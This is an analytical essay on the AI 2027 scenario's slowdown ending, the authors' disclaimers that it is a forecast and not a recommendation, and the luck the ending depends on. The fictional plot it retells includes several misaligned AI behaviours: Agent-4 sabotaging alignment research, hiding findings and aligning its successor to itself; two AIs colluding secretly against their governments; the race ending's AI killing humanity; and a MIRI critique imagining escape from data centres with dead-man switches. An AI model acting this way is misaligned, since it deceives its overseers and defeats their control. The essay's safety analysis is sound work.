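# The AI 2027 slowdown ending and its authors' statements that it is not a recommendation

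## What happens in AI 2027 and its slowdown ending?

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop between 2025 and about 2030. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, published it on 3 April 2025. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs take over its research and turn out not to share its goals. In October 2027 a committee votes on whether to keep using the most advanced of these AIs, and the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, the company keeps using it, and AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the company shuts that AI down and rebuilds with models whose reasoning people can read, and humans stay in control. The authors added a note to the slowdown ending saying that it is not a recommendation. In July 2026 they published a separate scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, about what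 they think should happen instead.

### Who wrote it and how

AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and much of it held up. OpenAI hired him a year later. They parted in mid-2024, and he founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel, as the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo wrote the content with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student who worked on the chip and security forecasts. Alexander volunteered to rewrite their drafts in a livelier style.

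Work on AI 2027 took more than a year. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled writing a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined about six months later. The authors worked forward one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They finished the race ending first and added the slowdown branch afterwards, from roughly the same premises, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

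AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. The AI Futures Project has now run the exercise more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. Eight to fourteen players spend four hours playing out the story from April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen it. Most runs end with someone building superintelligence. In some runs China invades Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. The group starts the game in April 2027 because it considers that the last point in the story that comes close to a robust prediction, and both endings take place well after it.

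The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI that matches humans across the board, but their median estimates were later. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the story's central event, had moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten, and other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

### The terms the story uses

Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI. Alignment means making an AI hold the goals and principles its developers intend. OpenBrain sets these out in a document called the Spec. A misaligned AI has other goals, whether or not it shows them. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

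*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that results when AIs speed up the research that produces better AIs, which then speed it up further. It uses a multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress at OpenBrain, the company in the story. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier excludes gains from adding more compute, which account for about half of AI progress at the start of the story.

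### The shared story, to October 2027

By early 2026, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5, and its American rivals are three to nine months behind. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. That year, its government starts merging the country's AI research under one company, DeepCent, and sends most new chips to a single guarded site at a nuclear power plant.

In January 2027 OpenBrain's model Agent-2 triples the pace of the company's algorithmic research. In February China steals the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI, so DeepCent can run Agent-2 itself. The President retaliates with cyberattacks, which do no serious immediate damage.

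Agent-3 follows in March. It is a better programmer than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. It no longer has to write out its reasoning in English, because it can pass long lists of numbers back to itself. AI 2027 calls this form of thought "neuralese", and people cannot read it directly. By June the company is making about a year of algorithmic progress every month, and most of its human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful.

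In September, Agent-4 does AI research better than any human. About 300,000 copies think at roughly 50 times human speed and make a year of algorithmic progress each week. Agent-4 is also misaligned, because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and rewarded honesty only where someone could check it. Its resulting goals are roughly to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. It is assigned to design the next model, Agent-5, and plans to align Agent-5 to itself rather than to the Spec.

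OpenBrain's safety staff find evidence against Agent-4, but no conclusive proof. Agent-3, which has the task of testing its successor, adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, and they get better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been quietly sabotaging the work. Probes of the model's internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and AI takeover. In a memo, the safety team asks the company to suspend Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and build a more transparent model, even if it is less capable. Company leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind.

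In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders hold summits demanding a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House responds by creating the Oversight Committee, a group of company leaders and government officials who jointly manage OpenBrain. Before the committee votes, the worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other staff answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give away America's lead.

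### The slowdown ending

In October 2027, the vote is 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain first locks the memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 share. The copies then have to message one another in plain English, which weaker models can read to collect their lies. The company also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, multiplying its expertise by five. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the original team at about ten people with a year or more of relevant experience. The enlarged team isolates older copies of Agent-4 and questions each about the same research. The copies contradict one another, and the team discovers that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read the internal workings of AI models and had hidden this to use it on its successor. This convinces OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

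Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English, so it speeds up AI research only 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned because its training is much the same, but anyone watching its reasoning would notice it plotting.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, DeepCent is catching up by November 2027, so the President turns to the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. The government effectively closes the advanced AI projects of the five leading American competitors and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. The competitors' leaders accept token payments and don't sue, and in return they and much of their staff join the merged project. The United States holds about 70% of world compute, but the remaining 20% is too scattered or too tied up in critical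 uses to move.

The Oversight Committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Some members fantasise about using the AIs to take over the world, but nobody acts on it. The committee agrees that all members must approve any change to the Spec, and that every member may read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AIs.

By December 2027, the slowdown has erased OpenBrain's lead, and the American and Chinese AIs are about equally capable. But OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute, so China expects to fall behind permanently. China wants both sides to slow down and is considering war if that doesn't happen. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international project and an international regulator. Engineers on both sides think they could verify an agreement, but neither government is convinced, and neither wants to look as if it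 is giving in. The two sides reach no agreement, and the United States tightens its export controls and requires tracking hardware in all chips.

By January 2028, hundreds of alignment researchers have spent a month testing training methods on Safer-1 and reading its reasoning to see which goals it learned. The result is Safer-2, which is aligned, has readable reasoning, and is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. DeepCent suspects its own model has the problem Agent-4 had. It can't accept a delay, so it picks a quick fix that everyone in the room thinks will probably work.

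In February 2028, Safer-3 speeds up research 200 times, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's model, and American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese progress by 40%. People can no longer follow Safer-3's reasoning directly, so they rely on Safer-2 to do it. When asked for strategy, Safer-3 gives the United States three options: hold back and let China overtake it, race hard enough to overpower China at the risk of nuclear war, or make a deal. The President chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose". Both countries open special economic zones where AIs direct the building of robot factories, and planners expect to make a million robots a month by the middle of the year.

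In April 2028, Safer-4 is superintelligent. Almost half a million copies work on AI research at 40 times human speed, and the alignment team cannot keep up. The test results look good, but AIs wrote most of the tests. Some researchers beg for more time and do not get it, because DeepCent is close behind. In May the President tells the public about the superintelligence, and OpenBrain releases a smaller version of the model with secret instructions to improve how people feel about AI.

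At a summit in June 2028, the Americans warn China that its new model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned. The Chinese run tests, which may have been sabotaged, and find nothing wrong. In July, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it doesn't care about China, and asks what Safer-4 will offer. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 will get the rest, and that DeepCent-2 will let Safer-4 do more or less as it likes on Earth.

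Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 don't trust each other, so they design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce their bargain, and new chips that can run nothing else. The two countries are to replace their old chips at the same pace. Once most of the chips on each side run Consensus-1, a government that broke the treaty would have to fight its own machines first. The AIs also draw up a decoy for the public, a peace treaty that gives each country nearly everything it wants and relies on the same chips. Safer-4 tells the White House about all of this, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Both governments sign the treaty, which is hugely popular.

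The Vice President easily wins the presidential election in November 2028. AI 2027 describes the election as mostly fair. In March, the Oversight Committee had agreed to give both major parties the same access to its AI, partly out of principle and partly because members feared that someone would blow the whistle.

In 2029 and 2030, robots, fusion power and cures for many diseases arrive. A basic income and foreign aid end poverty, even in developing countries, but wealth inequality grows enormously. Around 2030, protests break out in China. The government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup leads to democratic elections. Countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is controlled in practice by the United States. People begin to settle the solar system.

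The slowdown ending leaves open who ultimately rules. The committee might hand control of the AIs to Congress and, through it, to the public, or it might keep control for good. The authors call both futures plausible. Their AI 2027 summary puts the last part of this ending under the heading "OpenBrain Committee takeover".

### The race ending

The other branch also begins with a 6–4 vote, but to keep using Agent-4. A few quick fixes make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and by the end of 2027 officials, members of Congress and generals depend on Agent-5's advice. The President rejects China's offer of large concessions in exchange for a pause. After an arms build-up in 2028, the two countries make peace in 2029 by replacing their AIs with a jointly designed Consensus-1, much as in the slowdown ending. Here, however, both AIs that design it are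 misaligned, and so is Consensus-1. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 finds the remaining humans too much of an obstacle to its expanding factories. It releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill the few survivors.

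## What do the authors disclaim, and why did they write the ending anyway?

AI 2027 states in its introduction, just before the choice of endings, and again after the slowdown ending that the scenario is not advice. The three statements are worded differently and rule out different things.

### The introduction

In the introduction to AI 2027, the authors write that the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is predictive accuracy. This disclaimer covers both endings. In a footnote, which S.K. quotes in a comment on the LessWrong post *se gyges response to ai 2027*, they add that some people mix prediction with recommendation, hoping to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. They deny doing this and write, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass".

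Read literally, the footnote means the authors hope to avoid even the slowdown ending, in which people keep control of AI. That is stronger than declining to recommend it. At this point, readers still don't know which ending the authors consider more likely, which they prefer, or what they would do instead.

*The AI 2027 Report*, a blog post of 3 May 2025, one month after publication, reproduces the introduction with the sentence about recommendation already in it. So the authors did not add the sentence later to answer people who had taken the ending as a plan. They did add a note about their timelines in November 2025, which they marked with the date.

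Some readers never see the disclaimer. The print edition of AI 2027 has a different introduction, which omits it. Manuel, who shared the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum with Kokotajlo's permission, copied the first three sentences of the web introduction as a summary and stopped before the disclaimer.

### The box before the choice of endings

The second statement, titled "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation", comes in October 2027 of the story, after the Oversight Committee has heard both sides and before it votes. On the website it is one of many collapsible boxes, which the authors call "expandables", so a reader can go straight to the choice without opening it. The print version moves the text to an appendix and leaves only a pointer in the story, but the pointer includes the title, which states the main point.

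The authors based the race ending on what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same branching point and asked what would most likely keep humans in control instead. They call the result "importantly different from what we would recommend as a roadmap".

They then write that they do not endorse "many of the choices" in either branch. They give one example of a choice they do endorse, which is slowing down rather than racing. That endorsement compares only the two options in a single vote, so it doesn't imply that the slowdown is the best possible course or that they approve of what OpenBrain and the government do afterward. They do not list which of those later choices they accept or reject.

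They promise to publish recommendations later that will be "quite different from what is depicted here". As a preview, they link to a *TIME* op-ed about AI transparency. The recommendations came in July 2026, fifteen months after the scenario, when the group proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Until then, the page gave a month-by-month account of a path its authors did not recommend, and only the promise and the op-ed about the one they preferred.

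### The reminder after the slowdown ending

The last statement follows the slowdown ending, under the title "Reminder that this scenario is a forecast, not a recommendation". The authors repeat that they don't endorse many of the actions in either ending. They also doubt the slowdown ending on technical grounds, because they think it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment.

AI 2027 says its slowdown ending "does not represent a plan we actually think we should aim for". Its authors call it their best guess at how people could "successfully muddle through" with a mixture of luck, rude awakenings, changes of course, intense technical work and decent people winning power struggles.

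This goes further than the box before the choice, where the authors denied that the ending was a roadmap without saying what was wrong with it. Here they name things that nobody can arrange in advance, such as luck and the outcome of power struggles. They do not retract their claims that the story could happen and that, if things went well from this starting point, something like it was their best guess at how.

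Many people, "most notably Anthropic and OpenAI", seem to the authors to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending. The authors ask the companies to clarify their intentions, and say a ten-page scenario starting from the present or from some point in AI 2027 would be enough.

One of the authors' stated goals was to draw criticism from people more optimistic than themselves, which helps explain why they published an ending they don't endorse. It is hard to criticise a plan that nobody has written down, so they wrote down roughly what they took the optimists' plan to be. A company that finds the result alarming or unfair can respond by publishing the path it expects.

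The AI Futures Project offered outsiders $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, at least $250 for an argument that would have led the team to write AI 2027 substantially differently, and $100 for finding an error. David Abecassis, who contributed ideas and feedback early in the project, wrote an alternate branch, which the group links to from its site.

### Why the authors wrote a second ending

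The slowdown ending starts from a bad position because the authors wrote the race ending first and kept its first half, so they could change only what people did from the vote onwards. By then, DeepCent is close behind OpenBrain, which has put the misaligned Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity. The authors point out in the box that they carried over both the misalignment and the concentration of power.

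Advice given in April 2025 could have included steps that are no longer possible when the ending begins in October 2027, such as better security before China steals Agent-2 or negotiations with China before AIs take over the research. A rescue that starts that late will probably look worse than a plan that starts two years earlier. The authors don't make this argument in their disclaimers, but it follows from how they built the ending.

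The two branches also share the same story until the vote, so readers can trace the different outcomes to what people and AIs did afterward.

Eli Lifland gave a fuller account in the 2026 interview with AXRP. The host, Daniel Filan, understood that the team considered the race ending more likely, and asked why it had included another. Lifland answered from memory more than a year after publication, saying he was "trying to remember" the biggest reasons.

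The team wrote the slowdown ending partly to work out what success would look like and which decisions would lead to it rather than to failure. Lifland said the team found this useful for its own thinking as well as for readers.

In the published good ending, OpenBrain has its first aligned model, Safer-2, by January 2028, about three months after the vote. Lifland said the team tried for a while to write a safer version, which would still turn out well if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment. The team had trouble writing anything that seemed realistic, because a longer slowdown needed geopolitical assumptions that they found very hard to make. In the story, DeepCent has caught up by December 2027, so OpenBrain would fall behind if it alone delayed any further. Lifland considered the failed attempt valuable because it showed how much depended on alignment being quick to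 solve.

Filan asked whether humanity gets luckier than it should at several points in the ending, and Lifland agreed that it does. The authors put different probabilities on success, but Lifland thought all of them would accept that the people in the story could not be very confident of it, because they had too little leeway and the intelligence explosion was still "very, very uncomfortably fast".

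Lifland's other reason was that the team worried a single ending would make it seem more confident than it was. Two endings would also appeal to a wider range of people and show that the team considered both outcomes plausible.

Starting from October 2027 in their own story, a few forecasters could not find a believable route to a long pause. That is some evidence that such a pause would be hard to arrange so late, with the two countries almost level. It is much weaker evidence about a pause that governments start to arrange earlier. It is not evidence about whether a long pause would be a good idea, because the forecasters were judging what governments would do, not what they should do.

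### Forecast, conditional forecast and recommendation

A forecast is a claim about what will happen. A conditional forecast is a guess about how something would most likely happen, if it does. A recommendation is a claim about what someone should do. Without contradicting themselves, a person can expect one outcome, describe how another would most likely come about, and recommend actions that aim at neither.

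Suppose the world will take one of three courses, with success rates invented for this example. Racing ahead always ends in disaster. Muddling through works 20% of the time. Following a careful plan works 85% of the time, but governments are unlikely to adopt one.

| Course | Chance that the world tries it | Chance that it works if tried | Chance that the world tries it and it works | Share of all successes |
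|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Muddling through | 40% | 20% | 8% | about 65% |
| Careful plan | 5% | 85% | 4.25% | about 35% |

The total chance of success is 8% plus 4.25%, or 12.25%. The forecast probability of disaster is therefore almost 88%, and the most likely single course is racing.

If things went well, the world probably muddled through. That outcome accounts for 8 of the 12.25 percentage points assigned to good outcomes, or about 65%.

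Someone who can choose between the courses should choose the careful plan, because it has an 85% chance of working if tried, compared with 20% for muddling through. Muddling through accounts for more of the successes only because the world is eight times as likely to try it. That likelihood matters for guessing what happened, but it isn't a reason to choose muddling through.

The example also fits the one choice that the authors endorse. Someone who gives muddling through a 20% chance of success and racing a zero chance would vote for the slowdown in October 2027 but still refuse to call it a plan.

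Realism matters to a recommendation, because nobody chooses for the whole world and advice that governments will ignore may be worthless or even harmful. But an unlikely plan can still be the right one to argue for. Suppose that a campaign for the careful plan lowers the chance of muddling through from 40% to 30%. If all ten points go to the careful plan, the total chance of success rises from 12.25% to 18.75%. If the campaign backfires and all ten go to racing, it falls to 10.25%. The campaign breaks even when about 2.4 of the ten points go to the careful plan, so with these numbers the plan is worth promoting even if seven of the ten go to racing. It would need a larger share if it were less effective or if muddling through were more likely to succeed.

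One phrase in the box before the vote is ambiguous in this way. The authors write that they based the slowdown ending on what "would most likely instead lead to" humans remaining in control. This could mean the course of action with the best chance of working, which in the example is the careful plan, or the most likely way to succeed, which is muddling through. Someone who took it the first way could reasonably conclude that the ending was the authors' best idea. The rest of what they wrote supports the second meaning. They deny in the next sentence that the ending is a roadmap, and in the closing reminder they call it a guess about muddling through. Lifland's description, "if we condition on success, what does that look like?", is close to a definition of a conditional forecast.

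By these definitions, the race ending is the authors' forecast of what happens after the branching point, and the slowdown ending is a conditional forecast. They recommend Plan A, from 2026, which Kokotajlo presents as a proposal and not a prediction in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

### Can an ending written to turn out well be accurate?

The slowdown ending fits poorly with the authors' stated goal of predictive accuracy. In the introduction they write that they "weren't trying to reach any particular ending", which describes how they wrote the race ending. But they started the slowdown ending knowing that humans had to stay in control, and they went through several versions to reach that outcome.

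The two are consistent if accuracy means something different for each branch. The race ending is accurate if events would go that way after such a vote. The slowdown ending is accurate if it is one of the most likely ways that people could keep control from that point. Lifland's account suggests that the team applied such a standard. It had an idea for a more reassuring ending, with more time for alignment research, but dropped it because it did not seem realistic.

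For the ending to go well, the authors had to assume some good luck, either that rival governments would agree to a long pause or that researchers would solve alignment in a few months. They chose the second and admitted that it was optimistic. Which of the two is likelier is a matter of judgment, and neither their disclaimers nor Lifland's account gives a probability. Someone who thinks alignment will take many years would say that they chose wrongly, and that most futures in which people keep control involve a long pause.

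The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a response, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, in April 2025. It calls the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown. It adds, in the AI 2027 authors' defence, that the slowdown isn't meant to be realistic. But they called it a best guess, and Lifland said they found both outcomes plausible. If the ending does depend on miracles, that weakens it as a forecast, and the statement that it isn't a recommendation doesn't address this objection.

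Lifland told AXRP that even in the main story, the team tried to choose what was most likely only on the most important points, such as misalignment and government involvement, and then filled in details that it knew were individually unlikely. He recalled giving the specific goals of the story's AIs a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The team also didn't simply pick the most likely event for each month, which would have produced a story with too few surprises. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, it probably won't happen that month, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about two in three. Lifland thought the team had probably still included too few surprises.

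The authors also become less certain as the story goes on. They based the part up to the end of 2026 largely on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. By the branching point, they are guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than people, a task they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They write that they explored many other branches and are not particularly attached to this one.

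A conditional forecast is also hard to check. The authors hoped that concrete predictions would let people see years later who was right, and that works reasonably well for the early part of the story. But the slowdown ending can be tested only if something like the vote at its branching point happens and people then keep control. If AIs take over, nobody will learn whether the ending described the most likely way to avoid that. If no such vote happens, the ending remains untested even if things turn out well.

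Aiming for accuracy conflicts less with hoping to be wrong than it may seem. In the launch introduction that Manuel reposted, Kokotajlo hoped the scenario would "rhyme with reality enough to help us all prepare". People who prepare may change what happens, and the forecast would then be wrong for a good reason. This applies to the slowdown ending too, because a government that saw how narrowly the characters escape might start negotiating before 2027.

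Lifland's worry about seeming overconfident is harder to settle. Including a second ending shows that the authors did not consider disaster certain. But the two endings appear under the heading "Choose Your Ending", after a vote that goes 6–4 either way, and the disclaimers give no probability for either. A reader could easily conclude that the authors considered them about equally likely. They had written the race ending as the more plausible one, and a rough percentage beside each choice would have made that clear.

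## Where does the slowdown ending depend on luck?

In their closing reminder, the authors name five things that let people "muddle through" in the slowdown ending. They link the phrase to a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who used it to describe what he saw as the industry's default plan. The authors don't say which events they mean, but each item fits something in the story.

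| What the authors list | Events that fit it |
|---|---|
| Luck | Tests pick up Agent-4's sabotage, nobody starts a war, and the AIs' own safety evidence turns out to be right |
| Rude awakenings | The public reads the leaked memo, and copies of Agent-4 contradict one another under questioning |
| Pivots | OpenBrain returns to models that reason in English, and the government merges the American projects |
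| Intense alignment effort | Hundreds of researchers join and help produce an aligned model by January 2028 |
| Virtuous people winning power struggles | Enough committee members vote to keep the 2028 election fair |

### Catching Agent-4

OpenBrain's staff notice that Agent-4 is working against them. AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is "very plausible" they would have failed to notice. Agent-4 is already somewhat superhuman, and the authors are unsure how much effort or expertise a real company would devote to looking. They also suspect that an AI might need very little sabotage to align its successor to itself, which would leave less to find.

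In the story, the researchers' methods for checking Agent-4 barely work. Agent-4 recognises most of the tests because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work. Tracing its thoughts circuit by circuit is too hard even for Agent-3. The remaining clues are that Agent-4 performs better when researchers add noise, and that probes raise alarms, though they also do so when nothing is wrong.

The safety team's memo doesn't persuade the company's leaders, so the next step depends on someone leaking it. OpenBrain had sidelined or fired staff who sympathised with AI safety in May, for fear they would become whistleblowers. AI 2027 doesn't mark the leak as uncertain. Without the leak, the White House might still have stepped in, since officials were already nervous, but probably later and under less public pressure.

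The characters have some bad luck too, because the authors assume that Agent-4 thinks in neuralese. They write that if the first AIs to automate research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story should be more optimistic.

### The vote, and an AI that doesn't resist

If two of the ten committee members had voted the other way, the slowdown ending would have become the race ending. The chief executive had given them an easy alternative by proposing more safety training and better monitoring while work continued at almost full speed. AI 2027 treats the vote as uncertain by including both outcomes.

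The MIRI response that finds "miracles" in this ending gives its author's views, not those of the whole institute. The author doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously, because leaders used to managing people would ask for better oversight rather than a different kind of mind. The author doesn't hold this view firmly, since someone with an engineering background, such as Elon Musk or Sam Altman, might influence them.

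A stronger objection in the MIRI response is that Agent-4 does too little to resist after the vote. It runs the company's cybersecurity, yet it mostly keeps to its assigned tasks while people cut its communications and interrogate its older copies. The MIRI author expects such an AI to have read AI 2027, foreseen the shutdown, and prepared by escaping its data centres and setting up switches that trigger if anyone turns it off.

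The authors thought an escape by the AI was possible but not the most likely course, because someone would eventually notice and the AI would lose the company's trust. They add that they could be wrong. But a footnote to AI 2027's race ending describes Agent-4 as "more than likely" able to find weaknesses in the servers it runs on, after which it might control what the human teams see. If that is also true in the slowdown ending, the researchers are lucky that the interrogations give them real answers.

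### Three months to solve alignment

OpenBrain has an aligned model about three months after the vote. It first trains Safer-1 without neuralese and adds paraphrasers, programs that reword the model's reasoning so that it can't easily hide messages in its choice of words. According to a footnote, the company trains Safer-1 with help from Agent-4, because people can't keep up with the research alone. Agent-4 is misaligned, but it apparently doesn't corrupt the model that replaces it.

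The team then tests training methods by reading the models' reasoning, and might spend 40% of its compute on alignment training instead of 1%. AIs do all the coding and most of the thinking. The authors estimate that the same work would take hundreds of top researchers many years without AIs.

The MIRI author approves of readable reasoning but warns about selecting hard for models that seem safe. This is a form of what some safety researchers call "the most forbidden technique", training an AI against the signals people use to catch it misbehaving. In an invented example, the team trains 100 models, of which 10 are aligned, and reading their reasoning exposes 95% of the misaligned ones. The 10 aligned models pass, but so do four or five misaligned ones, which make up almost a third of the models that look aligned.

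The authors flag this step most clearly, since they say that the ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment. Kokotajlo was blunter in July 2026, in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox posted. Asked why companies couldn't fix problems in a month or two as they came up, he gave three main reasons:

- **Hidden failures.** A capable AI that knows its situation might realise that it is misaligned and conceal this until it no longer needs to. Developers can't simply run a test for that and correct the result.
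- **Repeated delays.** Developers may go through several kinds of AI on the way to superintelligence, with many training runs for each. If they have to stop and redo something several times, the delays add up.
- **Safety taxes.** A safe car costs more than one without seat belts or airbags. An aligned AI may similarly need extra compute or longer training, and both take time.

He also appealed to experience: "Most things take more than three months." He thought alignment would probably take more than a year, and that a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research.

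The slowdown ending's timetable is almost exactly the one Kokotajlo rejects, though he wasn't discussing that ending. A defender could answer that AIs fit years of research into those months. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20 times, so a month of work with it could equal 20 months of ordinary progress if alignment research speeds up as much as the rest. Kokotajlo had allowed for such help and found it plausible that a billion human-level AIs, thinking at 100 times human speed, could solve the problem in a few years. He also assumed that those AIs were aligned and honest, whereas Safer-1 is misaligned and useful only because people can read its thoughts.

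If alignment had taken a year in the story, OpenBrain would have had to choose between falling behind DeepCent and using a model it couldn't trust.

### Staying ahead of China without a war

America loses its lead over China during the delay, and OpenBrain recovers only because it has its American rivals' compute. By then AIs do all the research on both sides, so brilliant human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips.

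AI 2027 explains in a footnote that the merger is politically and legally possible only because the rival companies' leaders cooperate. A few months of lawsuits could have let DeepCent pull ahead. The MIRI author expects that if one country stops and goes back to older models, it will be overtaken. If both countries paused, enthusiasts would take the models elsewhere, so only a global moratorium seems likely to work, and that would be extremely hard to arrange.

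The MIRI author also objects that the real American companies are much closer together than OpenBrain and its rivals. In a reply below the article, Kokotajlo largely accepted this. He had come to see the race as closer, though he still considered a lead of a couple of months for one company a reasonable guess. If several companies were level, a vote at one of them would not slow the rest, so the President would have to merge or restrain them first.

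War is a danger for at least seven months. In December 2027, China is preparing to invade Taiwan. Two months later, the President chooses to race despite the risk of nuclear war, and the narration expresses the hope that "perhaps China won't go to war after all". AI 2027 clearly flags the risk, and China simply doesn't attack.

Tension eases in July 2028, when the two countries' AIs make their bargain. The bargain depends on an odd piece of luck, because DeepCent-2 happens to be misaligned in a way that makes it willing to betray China for little in return. An AI loyal to Beijing would presumably have bargained much harder. AI 2027 says in another footnote that AIs might by then be able to build excellent lie detectors, which the White House could use to convince China that its AI had betrayed it. But it answers that China wouldn't trust detectors built by American AIs, and that Chinese AIs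 might sabotage any they built.

### A safety case that AIs wrote

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use. OpenBrain needs one for each new model. Each model helps check or design the next, so an undetected mistake at any point could pass to every later model.

In the slowdown ending, AIs have written most of the safety case for Safer-4, the superintelligence. The alignment team knows that if Safer-4 is misaligned, the team will find out only when it is too late. Lifland said in his summary for AXRP that the people in the story aren't sure their improvements are working, "but it ends up that it was working".

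The story shows how easily the evidence that Safer-4 is safe could have been wrong, since the thoroughly misaligned DeepCent-2 passes Chinese safety tests. In the race ending, too, most people think alignment has been solved. By 2029 they have cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and peace with China, much as in the slowdown ending, but the AI is only waiting until it is sure to win. If Safer-4's safety case had been wrong, people might not have noticed for years.

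### The committee's restraint

In November 2027, some members of the Oversight Committee imagine taking over the world, and AI 2027 gives several reasons why nobody tries. Some members have scruples, and others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. Because the AIs' reasoning is readable, it is also harder to give them a secret loyalty to one person.

Those reasons may not last, because people can no longer read Safer-3's reasoning and later models can offer nearly risk-free ways of taking power. AI 2027 is most open about its uncertainty here, and doesn't settle whether the committee gives up its power. It says the committee can't hold the real power indefinitely while leaving democratic politics alone, and that members would most likely have settled the matter among themselves in 2028, even if outsiders couldn't tell.

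The MIRI author finds the calm election campaign especially hard to believe and calls it "hopium". He expects Trump to seek a third term if AI is going well, which would either break up the cooperation or lead Trump to have the AIs secure his re-election.

This step differs from the others because the authors wrote the ending so that humans would keep control, and a dictatorship of ten or twenty people would still meet that condition. They compare the committee to the "Conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, a few people who shape all later generations as they please. If a good outcome has to include democracy, the ending depends on one more piece of luck.

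### How the odds combine

The account above contains seven main steps: the warning signs appear and leak, the committee votes to slow down, alignment takes only months, OpenBrain recovers its lead, nobody starts a war, the last safety case is right, and the committee doesn't seize power. Suppose that each step has a 70% chance of going well, independent of the others. The chance that all seven go well is then 0.7⁷, or about 8%.

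For seven independent steps to have an even chance of all succeeding, each would need to succeed about 91% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, since AI 2027 gives no probabilities for the steps.

The steps aren't really independent, and this can change the result a great deal.

| Assumption | Chance that all seven steps go well |
|---|---|
| Each step has a 70% chance, independently | 8% |
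| The first has a 70% chance, and each later one has a 90% chance if all earlier ones went well | 37% |
| It is equally likely that every step has a 90% chance or that every step has a 50% chance | 24% |
| All seven go well together or fail together, with a 70% chance of going well | 70% |
| Six have a 70% chance, and delay cuts the chance of recovering the lead to 40% | 5% |

In the third row, each step still has a 70% chance when considered alone, but the total triples because the steps share a cause. For example, a company with an excellent safety team is more likely to catch Agent-4, to align its successor and to write a sound safety case. Someone who learns that the first steps went well should become more confident about the rest.

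The last row shows the opposite effect. A longer slowdown gives researchers more time for alignment, but it also helps DeepCent catch up and may make war more likely. Lifland's team ran into this problem when it tried to write a safer version of the ending.

The 8% figure, even if correct, is the chance of only this particular route to people keeping control. Any detailed story, including the race ending, looks unlikely when divided into enough steps. Some failures would also leave other ways to recover. For example, if nobody had leaked the memo, a second incident might have alarmed the government. If AIs turn out to be easy to align, several of the seven steps are unnecessary.

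### Could people survive a misaligned superintelligence?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that one failure need not be fatal. He objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet people in the same scenario cure cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argues that technology advancing that fast should also make people much harder to kill.

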